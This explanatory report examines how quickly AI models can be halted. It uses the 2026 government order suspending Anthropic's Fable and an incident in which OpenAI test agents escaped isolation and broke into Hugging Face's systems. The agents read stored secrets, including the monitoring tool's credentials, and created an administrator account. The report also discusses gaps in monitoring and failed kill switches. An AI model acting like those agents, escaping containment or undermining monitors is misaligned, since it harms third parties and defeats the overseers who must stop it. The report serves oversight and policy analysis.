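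The records for other platforms are less precise. Pingoru's *Amazon Bedrock — N. Virginia* (2026) copied a notice from Amazon's cloud service that covers all users in all regions but gives the time of the announcement, not of the cut-off. GitHub (2026) dated its suspension of Fable in its Copilot coding assistant to June 12 but did not give the hour. Google Cloud and Microsoft's Foundry also offered Fable, but neither seems to have published a cut-off time. The time-to-halt was therefore at least 4 hours 38 minutes.

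Some companies that had built Fable into their products learned of the halt through error messages. At 4:25 the next morning, Netlify, a web hosting company, posted that requests to Fable were failing, according to Pingoru's *AI Gateway* (2026). GitLab's *Duo* (2026) says users of its coding assistant got errors until engineers removed the model from the service. This inconvenienced customers but is encouraging for anyone planning a halt, because access ended even at companies that hadn't yet changed anything themselves.

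It isn't public how much of the 4 hours 38 minutes went on talking, deciding or technical work, so the figure doesn't measure how fast Anthropic's engineers can switch off a model. Chief executive Dario Amodei and other Anthropic officials were still arguing their case to the administration after it told them that export controls were coming. The conditions were also fairly easy compared with an order at three on a Sunday morning. Anthropic had at least four hours' warning, and the directive arrived at 2:21 on a Friday afternoon in San Francisco, where the company is based.

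A faster shutdown would have made little difference to how long the public had access to Fable. The model was available for a little over three days, and only about 6% of that time came after the directive.

The written order also set no time limit for Anthropic. It took effect immediately, so on the government's interpretation, each foreign user who got an answer from Fable at 9 p.m. was receiving an unlicensed export. Lutnick had warned of civil and criminal penalties for non-compliance. Like "forthwith" in the nuclear accident convention, "immediately" gives a regulator no standard for judging whether a response time of a few hours was good or bad.

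### Why an order about foreigners stopped everyone

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter required Anthropic to get a licence "until further notice" before exporting either model to any destination or providing it to any foreign person, according to News Times' *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026). It didn't order the company to shut down the models, and US citizens inside the country could in principle have continued to use both.

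Anthropic cut off all users because it had no reliable way to check their nationality in real time. Blocking foreign internet addresses would not have been enough, because under a rule on "deemed exports", giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. Anthropic therefore could not give access to a Canadian in Chicago or to its own foreign employees.

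Anthropic could target the halt precisely in other ways. It withdrew two models and left the rest running, including Claude Opus 4.8, its most capable remaining model. Two weeks later, Lutnick let it restore Mythos 5 to a list of named organisations and their foreign staff, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). A developer can sort its traffic by model or customer because it already records both. To target a halt by any other category, such as nationality or type of use, it would need to build a way to identify that category before the order arrives.

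An order controlling only the model weights could have backfired. Rozenshtein points out that it would not have affected ordinary users, who never receive the weights, but would have locked out Anthropic's foreign researchers, including some of the people needed to fix the problem. Lutnick's order also covered these employees, and he did not exempt them for Mythos 5 until June 26.

It is also uncertain whether the government had the authority to go this far. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that three Commerce opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 treated remote use of cloud software as outside export controls. A user who sends Fable a question never sees its weights or code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* suggests Commerce could reply that rivals can use a model's answers to train a copy, but considers this argument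 a stretch. Rozenshtein is more sympathetic and calls the legal framework plausible on its face.

On June 23 Legion LegalTech, a Fable customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order. Anthropic objected to the order but complied. A company that went to court before complying might have taken days or weeks to stop, and better engineering would not have shortened that delay.

### What outsiders could check

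Willison's script was an informal public check of compliance. AI Pulse's *Claude Fable 5 Status* (2026) extended the idea by testing every five minutes whether Fable was back, both on Anthropic's API and on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models. These checks cost little to run, don't rely on the developer's word, and could reveal a public restart within minutes.

Outsiders could confirm only that particular accounts could not reach Fable by particular routes. Most never had access to Mythos 5, so they couldn't test whether it was off. They also couldn't see whether Anthropic's foreign employees had stopped using either model. No government agency appears to have published a check of compliance, that night or later.

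Customers may hold better evidence. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised them to check whether any provider was still routing requests to the models and to keep records of when access stopped. An inspector who collected such records from every platform could calculate minute-by-minute coverage, the share of the named systems that had stopped.

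### What the order did not test

The order restricted who could use two finished models. Lutnick did not tell Anthropic to stop training new ones or to show that its weights were secure. The models probably kept running during the suspension. In that time, Anthropic developed a new safeguard for Fable, and researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested it, which would normally require running the model.

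The government also had to deal with only one developer. An official told Axios that other companies' models did not pose the same threat because they fell short of Mythos's level. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the administration asked OpenAI to limit the launch of its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners, but holding back a new product is easier than withdrawing one people already rely on. If several developers had to stop on the same day, each might wait to see whether its rivals stopped.

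The episode is therefore good evidence that a cooperative company can cut off public access to a model on its own and its partners' servers within an evening. It provides very little evidence about cases where the developer refuses or the model's weights are already on other people's computers.

### Was the order justified?

The administration described the order as a last resort. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, said that the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Amodei refused a request to fix it or withdraw the model. Kessler told Congress that the decision rested on the government's evaluation of the risk, not on a phone call. Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* points out that Anthropic itself had judged the version without safeguards too dangerous for general release, so if users could easily get round Fable's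 safeguards, the risk might have been large enough to justify intervention.

Anthropic replied that the jailbreak was narrow and had revealed only a few minor, already known vulnerabilities. It later tested other models, including much weaker ones, and all of them could reproduce the single attack demonstration in Amazon's report. Katie Moussouris, a security executive who read the report, told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with it. Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wants it to do so through a process set in law, with clear technical standards.

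The main factual dispute is over how much the jailbreak added to what attackers could already do with other models. The two sides also disagreed about what to do while experts worked that out. Officials wanted Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model first, but Anthropic thought the evidence was too weak to justify recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people.

### How access returned

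Lutnick lifted the licence requirement for both models on June 30, 18 days after imposing it. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, reports that Anthropic promised to let federal authorities test future frontier models before release. The company had also trained a new classifier (a smaller AI system that screens requests) that blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time.

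Fable returned to Anthropic's own platforms on July 1 and to the Amazon, Google and Microsoft clouds soon afterwards, so the halt, too, ended at different times on different platforms. The new classifier blocks more harmless requests than the old one. Within days, some users complained that Fable would no longer answer basic biology questions or help with some ordinary coding tasks.

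## The July 2026 OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their isolation and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Less than three weeks after Fable returned, OpenAI began shutting down the model involved, which few people outside the company had heard of. No government ordered OpenAI to stop anything, so its own staff had to notice the problem, decide what to shut down and find every copy of the model. The case covers detection by a developer, as well as the internal testing and training that Lutnick's order to Anthropic did not cover.

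On August 26, OpenAI published a technical report that times many of the incident's events to the minute. Readers can use these times to score the incident against the 7-1-7 target that health officials use for outbreaks, which allows seven days to detect, one to notify and seven to respond. OpenAI either meets the target or misses it badly, depending on which dates the scorer picks.

### The sequence of events

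| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 26 | Agents gain internet access that OpenAI did not intend them to have |
| Late May | An internal OpenAI team notices some of this activity |
| June 27 | A monitoring tool raises an alert, and on-call staff let the evaluation continue |
| July 5 | OpenAI opens a security incident |
| July 7 | OpenAI resumes its cybersecurity evaluations |
| July 8 | Agents regain internet access |
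| July 11 | Agents run their first commands on Hugging Face's servers |
| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion without knowing who is behind it |
| July 19 | OpenAI receives another alert, and staff begin stopping the active runs of the evaluation |
| July 20 | OpenAI links its agents to the intrusion, tells Hugging Face and blocks the evaluation |
| July 21 | OpenAI discloses its role to the public |
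| July 23 | Staff have reported the whole model family shut down |
| July 25 | OpenAI stops all training and inference of the main model and its derivatives |
| July 29 | OpenAI shuts down one more checkpoint that it had missed |

The main model in the intrusion was a research prototype that OpenAI never planned to release. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells to the public with more safeguards, played a smaller part. OpenAI reported shutting down the prototype and related models but did not mention shutting down Sol. An order to halt "the models involved" would have covered both the prototype and Sol.

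### Three warnings before the breach

OpenAI staff had at least three chances to intervene before July 11. In late May, an internal team saw an agent exchanging messages with other agents and reaching the internet when it was not allowed to. Five weeks later, the people running incident response still did not know how significant this was, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

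The second warning, on June 27, two weeks before the breach, did reach responders. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* recounts that a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity and responders correctly traced it to the evaluation. On-call staff then advised that nobody needed to stop the run. A faster alert would not have helped, because detection and notification both worked and the failure was in the decision not to stop it.

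The July 5 incident raises the most serious doubts about judging readiness by speed. The agents had generated so much activity that one of OpenAI's internal services went down late on July 4. Staff investigated the next day, took the service offline, and had a rebuilt version running by 01:16 Coordinated Universal Time (UTC) on July 6. Measured from the outage, detection took one day, notifying the right people took none, and the response took one, all well within the 7-1-7 targets. But the agents were back on the internet less than 47 hours after the rebuild.

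The staff had fixed the faults they found, but had not understood that the agents were working together and would look for another way out. Response time measures how long people take to finish what they set out to do, so a team that misunderstands the problem can still have a very short response time.

OpenAI wrote in its August 26 technical report that some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, but in a blog post published the same day it wrote that they "should have". The blog post is more candid, and its judgment is hard to dispute given the June 27 alert.

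### Detection took 54 days, or 11, or 8, or almost none

To measure how long detection took, a scorer has to choose when the incident began and when it was detected. Each start and end date below could reasonably be used.

| Emergence | Detection | Time taken | Within seven days? |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 26, first unintended internet access | Late May, internal team notices | 0–5 days | Yes |
| May 26, first unintended internet access | June 27, monitoring alert | 32 days | No |
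| May 26, first unintended internet access | July 19, monitoring alert | 54 days | No |
| July 8, internet access regained | July 19, monitoring alert | 11 days | No |
| July 11, first commands on Hugging Face | July 19, monitoring alert | 8 days | No |
| July 11, first commands on Hugging Face | By July 16, Hugging Face detects the intrusion | 5 days at most | Yes |

The July 19 alert is too late whichever starting point is used. The closest result is eight days, or 7 days and 20 hours by the exact timestamps. Time zones also affect the count. The agents regained internet access at 00:06 UTC on July 8, which was the afternoon of July 7 in San Francisco, so a scorer using local dates would get 12 days instead of 11.

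The first row fits the public health rules better if the May activity was part of the same event, because those rules count a record made by anyone as detection. That connection is debatable. OpenAI starts its account of the intrusion itself on July 8 and found no evidence linking some of the May activity to it. But the agents that broke into Hugging Face ran on a model that OpenAI trained during the earlier activity, and OpenAI suspects that the model's training reinforced the behaviour.

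Using the late-May detection date would still leave the overall score poor, because the delay would move from detection to notification. If OpenAI detected the problem by May 31, the people responsible for the response took at least 49 more days to understand what was happening, and the notification limit is one day. This is a good reason to publish every interval, since a company that reported only its detection time could choose the May date and look fast.

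July 20 could also be used as the detection date, which would add a day to each result that ends on July 19. The July 19 alert concerned agents moving through OpenAI's own network, and OpenAI says nothing connected them to Hugging Face at the time. Staff found that link the next day. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, notes that the company did not know about the breach until a week after it happened. The company might have taken even longer if the agents had not moved through its own network that weekend.

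Hugging Face was faster to detect the intrusion. The first commands ran on its servers on Saturday, July 11, and in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), dated the following Thursday, the company wrote that it had detected them "earlier this week". It also promised that a serious warning would now page a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that weekend cover had been weak.

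The victim's detection time is a poor measure of the developer's readiness, though. Hugging Face could clean up its own servers but couldn't stop the model. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on July 17, but only as a customer worried about its own data. When the two companies shared findings on July 20, Hugging Face reported that the name of an OpenAI server had appeared in its investigation. It isn't clear when Hugging Face found the name, but if it was before that day, a call to the right person at OpenAI could have saved time. That is a practical reason to run the contact tests described earlier.

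### A pass and a fail from the same record

The response is easier to date, but its end could be set at several points. OpenAI blocked the evaluation on July 20, received reports on July 23 that the model family had been shut down, stopped all training and inference on July 25, and shut down the last known checkpoint on July 29. The 7-1-7 target allows seven days for the response. Counting from July 20, OpenAI meets it if the response ended on July 25 but misses it if the response ended on July 29.

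The 7-1-7 method uses the slowest required action, so nine days is the better answer. But anyone who scored the response on July 27 would have recorded five days and had no reason to doubt it.

A generous scorer could find that the incident met all three parts of the target. This scorer would start the clock on July 11, count Hugging Face's disclosure on July 16 as detection, take OpenAI's message to Hugging Face on July 17 as evidence that the developer had been notified, and end the response on July 23. The intervals would be five, one and six days. A strict scorer would use May 26, July 19, July 20 and July 29 for the same four points and get 54, one and nine days.

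Both versions use real dates, but the generous one is wrong because Hugging Face had detected the intrusion before it published anything, and on July 17 OpenAI did not know that its own agents were responsible. A reader who saw only "5-1-6" could not tell that it was wrong. For an AI halt, someone other than the developer should set the milestones before an incident, because afterwards everyone involved knows which choice makes them look good.

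None of the response times measures how quickly OpenAI ended the break-in, because it had mostly ended before OpenAI stopped the evaluation. Two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI models, and the chief scientist of the nonprofit Redwood Research examined the agents' behaviour on site at OpenAI. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), says that many of the agents' runs, including those of the main coordinators, had ended by the morning of July 12, and that activity against Hugging Face then fell sharply. Hugging Face removed what was left. OpenAI stopped the evaluation a week later, so doing so did not cause the fall.

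### Five and a half hours on a Sunday

Stopping the agents on July 19 could have made a difference, because they were still active inside OpenAI. The alert came at 12:03 UTC, 5:03 a.m. on a Sunday in San Francisco.

| Time (UTC) | Event | Time since the alert |
|---|---|---|
| 12:03 | The monitoring tool raises the alert | 0 |
| 14:43 | Agents are reading 956 stored secrets | 2 h 40 min |
| 16:48 | An agent creates an administrator account for itself | 4 h 45 min |
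| 17:34 | An agent solves the problem that the evaluation had set it | 5 h 31 min |
| 17:37 | Staff begin stopping the active runs | 5 h 34 min |
| 00:55, July 20 | Staff delete the administrator account | 12 h 52 min |

The 956 secrets included credentials for the monitoring tool that had raised the alert. Agents with such credentials might be able to interfere with the next alert. Detection within five and a half hours would be fast for measles, but these agents gained administrator control of a research cluster in less time.

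OpenAI's 5 hours 34 minutes and the 4 hours 38 minutes or more that Fable took to go offline measure different intervals. Fable's figure covers the time from a written order to the last answer an outside user received. OpenAI's covers the time from an alert to when staff began to stop the runs, so it includes the time they spent working out what was wrong. OpenAI has not published when somebody decided to stop the runs or when the last one ended. Without those two times, outsiders can't calculate a time-to-halt for the evaluation, even though OpenAI has timed much of the surrounding activity to the minute.

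### The checkpoint that OpenAI missed

Over the next ten days, OpenAI expanded the shutdown in stages, from the active runs to the whole evaluation, then the model family, then everything derived from the model. OpenAI twice appeared to have finished. According to its technical report, staff had reported all workloads of the model family shut down by July 23, yet the company stopped "all training and inference" related to the main model on July 25. This suggests that the staff's report was incomplete.

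On July 28, OpenAI (2026) said publicly that it had "deactivated, encrypted, and restricted" the prototype. The next day it shut down another checkpoint from the same family. The July 28 statement could still be accurate if this checkpoint was a close relative of the prototype and not a version of it. Even so, a member of the family had stayed available for six days after OpenAI's staff reported that the family had been shut down.

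OpenAI describes the checkpoint as "low-traffic", meaning it handled few requests. That probably explains why staff missed it, and the practical danger may have been small for the same reason. But a team that searches for a model by looking for heavy use will tend to overlook forgotten copies. It will also tend to overlook hidden ones, since a developer that wanted to keep a copy running through a halt would give it very little traffic.

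The missed checkpoint also shows that coverage can be overstated when the list of checkpoints is incomplete. If the company's list had 24 checkpoints and staff stopped them all, they would report 100% coverage. If there were also a 25th that nobody had listed, the true figure would be 96%, and checking the other 24 wouldn't reveal the error. Anthropic didn't have this problem with Fable in June, since a company knows which models it sells. Research copies are harder to track because staff make them freely and may have no reason to tell anyone.

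Nobody outside OpenAI seems to have confirmed any of these stops. Wijk and colleagues spent six days in total at the company, which gave them more than a thousand transcripts that included the agents' reasoning. But the period they reviewed, June 26 to July 13, ended before the first shutdown, and their review excluded the company's response. They didn't see OpenAI's technical report before it was published. OpenAI hired the security company CrowdStrike to help validate its findings, but describes no outside check that every copy had stopped. The time-to-verify for this halt therefore has no end date.

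### The training pause

OpenAI also stopped work that was not directly related to the agents. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on August 18, describes three measures. Immediately after the incident, OpenAI paused frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could run code or use tools that reached the internet. It later paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. It also put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold, and the run was still on hold on August 26.

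*OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reports that this was the first time OpenAI had paused any of its AI development over safety concerns. The pause covered some of the company's most advanced training, but it was narrow as a halt because smaller training runs, other research and work on customer products continued.

The incident was only one reason for the pause. OpenAI had early evidence that an unreleased model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level for hacking ability in its safety policy, which committed the company to pausing development at that point. OpenAI told reporters that its new safeguards were not a direct reaction to the Hugging Face incident, but the dates suggest that the incident contributed to the pause. If the two-week pause was over by August 18, it began by August 4, at least three days before the company determined that Astra might have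 critical capabilities.

OpenAI gives the length of the pause but no start or end date, so outsiders can't work out how long it took to begin or how quickly training stopped once someone gave the instruction. The two-week length shows how long the company was willing to wait, which matters for a lasting halt, but it doesn't measure readiness to start one. The pause also applied to only one company. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, told reporters that developers and countries should start building tools to coordinate such pacing.

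### Thirty minutes to rule out a real emergency

OpenAI's new rule about alerts is the change most relevant to a halt. The company has expanded its chain-of-thought monitoring, in which AI systems check a model's actions and the reasoning it writes out as it works. It aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after these monitors detect something worrying. For the most severe alerts, such as a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the system pages safety, security and research staff at any hour. If they can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, the company expects them to pause the activity.

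The second half hour matters most because it changes what happens when people are unsure. On June 27, on-call staff could let the evaluation continue because they saw no need to stop it. Under the new rule, they would have had to show that nothing was wrong to keep it running. They could not have shown this because the alert was real and they had already traced it to its source.

On July 19, the rule would have required a pause by 12:33, about two hours before the agents were reading OpenAI's secrets. This assumes the system would have classed the alert as severe, which isn't certain. The alert came from an ordinary security tool and flagged unusual requests, and staff only later connected it to the evaluation.

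Like the NRC's 15-minute limit, a timeliness target for halting AI can't start counting until an instrument detects the danger. Detection was the main problem in July. OpenAI's chain-of-thought monitors already covered many training runs and most of its internal coding agents, but not the evaluations in which the agents escaped.

OpenAI now requires monitoring for all evaluations and reinforcement learning that involve tool use and models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. It estimates that the monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models. Managers under pressure to save money could be tempted to narrow the monitoring again.

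The rule also sets no time limit for carrying out the pause. Suppose an agent does something dangerous at 02:00 and a monitor detects it at 02:10. The alert could arrive at 02:40 and the decision at 03:10, all within OpenAI's targets. If staff then need two hours to find and stop every run, the activity lasts until 05:10. Stopping the runs might be slow because, in August, OpenAI was still developing tools that would let responders halt evaluations across the company by type of agent or task.

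### The estimate that current monitoring would have worked

OpenAI says that its current monitoring would have caught the initial activity and paged its security team "more than a day" before the agents breached Hugging Face. The page would therefore have come by about July 10. Counting from July 8, detection would have taken about two days instead of 11, within the seven days that 7-1-7 allows for detection.

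This retrospective estimate is probably too favourable. OpenAI acknowledges that it used what it learned from the investigation to improve the monitor's ability to spot this type of behaviour, so testing the improved monitor on the same incident is weak evidence that it would catch a new one. The result would be more convincing if the monitor caught an escape its designers had never seen and OpenAI published the number of false alarms it raised.

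Agents may also leave fewer clues next time. In July the agents often wrote openly about what they were doing, which made a retrospective search fairly easy. Forlini notes that research, including work by Anthropic, has found that a model's written reasoning does not always accurately reflect its goals. Pachocki told reporters that OpenAI designs its training to minimise the chance that models learn to hide their intentions.

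A page is also only a message, and OpenAI's staff left the evaluation running after they received one on June 27. The estimate therefore depends as much on the 30-minute rule as on the monitor. It also depends on whether tired people would follow that rule at five in the morning if a pause might ruin an expensive run.

OpenAI is working to depend less on people by building a system that would end an evaluation if nobody answered a page within a short time, and its long-term aim is fully autonomous shutdown for severe problems. On September 2, it told two members of Congress who had asked about the incident that it was still building this capability, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI tells House Democrats it is building automated shutdown capability* (2026). The company did not send them the incident logs, so they could not check its timeline.

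Eighteen days later, an OpenAI research model escaped from a restricted training environment. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the kill switch failed and that OpenAI paused training again.

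## Deadlines in AI shutdown bills and incident-reporting rules

On July 23, 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face intrusion, members of the US House of Representatives proposed two bills that would let the government order an AI developer to stop (Reuters, *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident, lawmakers propose 'kill switch'*, 2026). Neither has become law. The bills set deadlines for reporting an incident, as do existing rules in California, New York and the European Union. None of these bills or rules sets a general maximum time for stopping a model or for checking that it has stopped.

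### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu (Democrat) and Nathaniel Moran (Republican) proposed the *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917; U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). The bill would give the Secretary of Homeland Security 90 days after enactment to require large AI companies to be able to stop inference, cut off users and shut a model down. The requirement would apply to companies that offer outsiders a model built with more than $100 million of computing power and that earn at least $500 million a year from such models. A developer that used its models only internally would be exempt, however capable they were.

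The Secretary could order a shutdown after a "covered incident", such as a loss of control or a model hiding its actions from a monitoring system. The company would have to report the incident within 15 days of becoming aware of it. After receiving a shutdown order, it would have to confirm "as soon as practicable" that it had complied. The Secretary would then have to verify this through an audit, operating data or an inspection, but the bill sets no deadline for the verification.

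The deadlines for appeals are much more precise. A company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and the Secretary has five days to rule. If the Secretary doesn't answer, the request fails. The order stays in force throughout, so an appeal would not delay the halt.

The bill sets no maximum shutdown time and doesn't require companies to test their shutdown tools. The Secretary could probably add a time limit by rule or in an order, and would also have to publish voluntary shutdown standards within 180 days. The lack of required tests is more serious because a company that corrects a "technical defect" within 30 days of discovering it would not violate the law. If a company had never tried its shutdown tool and the tool failed on the day of an order, the company could argue that it had just discovered a defect and had 30 days to fix it. Regular mandatory tests would probably reveal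 most such defects before an emergency.

The bill might not have covered the July intrusion. Its definition of a covered incident excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing", and OpenAI's agents were taking part in a test when they escaped. The government could argue that the bill defines red-teaming as happening in a controlled environment, which Hugging Face's servers were not. The sponsor's copy of the text is dated July 13, eight days before OpenAI's disclosure, so the drafters probably didn't have this case in mind.

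The text never mentions training, so an order might not apply to a training run. It also sets no end date for an order and no conditions for lifting one.

### Emergency orders under the FRONTIER Act

Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, led the second bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). Section 8 would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend the development, deployment or internal use of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The term roughly means a present or impending risk that one incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The Secretary could therefore stop a training run before anyone was harmed.

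An order would take effect when the developer received it and would have to include "a timeline for compliance". That requirement is the closest any of these texts comes to a time-to-halt target. Under section 8, the Commerce Department would have had to give Anthropic a time limit in its June directive, and Congress would have received a copy within three days. But a company would learn its time limit only when the order arrived, so it couldn't rehearse meeting it.

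The Secretary could issue a provisional order lasting up to 45 days on a preliminary determination. The developer would have 10 days to request a hearing, and the Secretary would have 30 days to hold it and decide. If both used all their time, the decision would come on day 40, leaving five days to issue a final order before the provisional one lapsed. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it after a new finding of imminent risk.

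No court could review a provisional order until the Secretary issued a final one, except on constitutional grounds. That would prevent a lawsuit from delaying an urgent halt, but a company could lose its main product for six weeks because of weak evidence. As a partial safeguard, the Secretary must first give the developer a chance to fix the problem, unless the risk is too imminent. The bill doesn't limit how long the developer has, so this step could delay a halt by hours or weeks.

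Section 8 also covers models that a developer makes by modifying the one named in the order. This would help with forgotten copies like the checkpoint that OpenAI missed in July. But it covers only a model's descendants, so the order would have to name earlier checkpoints separately.

Section 8 has no step for verifying compliance. A developer that ignored an order could be fined $10 million a day, and anyone who wilfully broke it could go to prison for up to ten years, but the violation would first have to be detected. Another part of the bill lets the Commerce Department require an extra assessment of the largest developers by a licensed outside auditor. Officials might use this to check a halt, though the bill sets no deadline for it either.

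A minor provision of the bill would make contact tests easier by requiring large developers to give the government a first, second and third point of contact. The bill doesn't require any of them to answer at night.

The two bills would also conflict. FRONTIER would make section 8 the only way for the federal government to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk, unless another law expressly refers to that section. The Kill Switch Act contains no such reference. If Congress passed both bills unchanged, a company could challenge a Homeland Security order on that ground. The same clause would bar officials from issuing another export-control letter like the one in June if they based it on imminent catastrophic risk.

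### When the reporting deadline starts

State laws focus on transparency. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus on requiring frontier model developers to adopt and publish safety frameworks. California's SB 53, signed in 2025, also gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act allows 72 hours.

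FRONTIER would give developers 72 hours to report an incident to the Commerce Department, and 24 hours to tell law enforcement if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. An earlier discussion draft allowed 15 days, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*. That draft was the Great American AI Act, which Obernolte and Trahan had released a few weeks before, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

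The difference between a 72-hour and a 15-day reporting deadline could have mattered in July. If the deadline had run from OpenAI's monitoring alert of June 27, a 72-hour report would have been due on June 30, eleven days before the agents ran their first commands on Hugging Face's servers. A 15-day report would have been due on July 12, the day after those first commands.

OpenAI could reply that its staff saw no reason to stop the evaluation after that alert, so they did not know they had an incident to report. If a deadline starts when a company becomes aware of an incident, the company has a reason to delay concluding that one has occurred. FRONTIER's wording is better because the 72 hours start when the developer learns facts "sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred. Outsiders can check what those facts were, much as the NRC checks when a reading became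 available in a control room.

Neither bill limits the time between a company's report and the government's decision. The closest rule would give FRONTIER's outside auditors up to 72 hours to alert the Secretary after they decide that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk. That is a long time for an imminent risk. In June, by contrast, Amazon's warning about Fable reached the Treasury Secretary on the same day White House officials heard it.

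The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay", as The Next Web notes. A voluntary code of practice sets deadlines for the first report: two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm. It is unsettled whether the EU's rules apply to the July intrusion. OpenAI has signed the code, so the five-day limit would seem to fit, but the company says that the main model involved was internal and that it never put the model on the market.

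Governments may also need to warn each other. In September 2026 the US government announced a channel with China for AI incidents. To judge whether a warning through it was late, the two governments would need to agree on what counts as an incident, which event starts the clock and how long the warning may take. Without those terms, lateness would be as hard to judge as it is under the nuclear accident convention, which requires notification "forthwith".

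### Stopping a model has no standard deadline

Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has had the legal power to require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose AI model in the EU market. The AI Act doesn't say how quickly the developer must comply. The Next Web reports that outsiders don't know whether the Commission has used the power, because the EU's AI Office publishes nothing about it. The power is also narrower than a halt, since a company could presumably comply by cutting off European customers while continuing to train the model and use it elsewhere.

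The table sets out the time limits by interval, using the two US bills as their sponsors proposed them in July.

| Interval | AI Kill Switch Act | FRONTIER Act | State and EU rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergence to detection | None | None | None |
| Detection to report | 15 days | 72 hours, or 24 if life is at imminent risk | California: 15 days, or 24 hours if life is at imminent risk. New York: 72 hours. EU code: 2 to 15 days |
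| Report to halt order | None | None | None |
| Halt order to full stop | None | Set in each order | None |
| Full stop to company's confirmation | "As soon as practicable" | None | None |
| Confirmation to independent verification | Required, with no time limit | Not required | None |
| Halt order to ruling on an appeal | 48 hours to file, then 5 days | 10 days to file, then 30 days | None specific to a halt |
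| Length of the halt | No limit | 45 days, then renewable periods of 90 days | No limit |

Reporting is the only step with a numerical limit in every column. A company could meet every reporting deadline and still take a week to shut down a model. Appeals also have firm limits, but those protect the company from an unjustified halt and don't help to end a dangerous activity sooner.

There is a reasonable case for leaving the shutdown time open. A hospital or power company might depend on a model, and switching it off within minutes could do more harm than a slower change to a backup. The Kill Switch Act directs the Secretary to consider the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure, which would be harder with a single limit for every model. However, the law could set a default, such as four hours to end public access, and let the Secretary change it in individual orders. Companies would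 then have a target to practise against.

The lack of a deadline for verification is harder to defend. Checking a halt is far less disruptive than the halt itself, and until someone checks, the public is relying on the company's word. If officials do not yet know how long a proper check takes, the law could at least require them to begin within a day and publish how long it took.

### The bills in December 2026

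In September, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Sen. John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* that the Republican senator was about to propose his own kill switch bill, and that senators expected none of the AI bills to advance. By December, attention had shifted to three broader proposals, which Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compare in *The strongest AI bills yet*. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

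| Proposal | Main sponsor | Main approach | Who assesses the models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revised FRONTIER Act | Representative Trahan | Evaluations, with no binding federal safety standards | Independent organisations |
| MONITOR Act | Senator Adam Schiff | Government approval before a model's release | Independent organisations |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Representative Don Beyer and two others | Government safety standards and limits on the pace of development | Government evaluators inside the companies |

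The three proposals would leave stronger state laws in place. The original FRONTIER Act would have overridden state rules on incident reporting, and the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) named SB 53 and RAISE among the laws affected. Obernolte has not formally joined the revised version.

Hashim and colleagues mention no maximum shutdown time, drill or verification deadline in any of the three, though their short news article could easily have left out such details. They consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest but see its slow start as its biggest problem. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency halt orders almost immediately, while most of the other measures would take 18 months to take effect. If the provision for evaluators is among those delayed, the government could order a halt more than a year before it had evaluators inside the companies to verify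 it.

The White House has moved faster on outside scrutiny, giving frontier developers until December 31 to hire external safety auditors. Any of the bills that Congress hasn't passed when its current term ends in early January will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

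## How time-to-halt could be defined, drilled and scored

Under the FRONTIER Act as its sponsors proposed it in July, officials would set a deadline in each halt order. Officials and developers have no agreed way to measure whether a company could meet that deadline. The regimes for outbreaks, nuclear accidents and diverted plutonium suggest what such a measure would need, although none has every feature.

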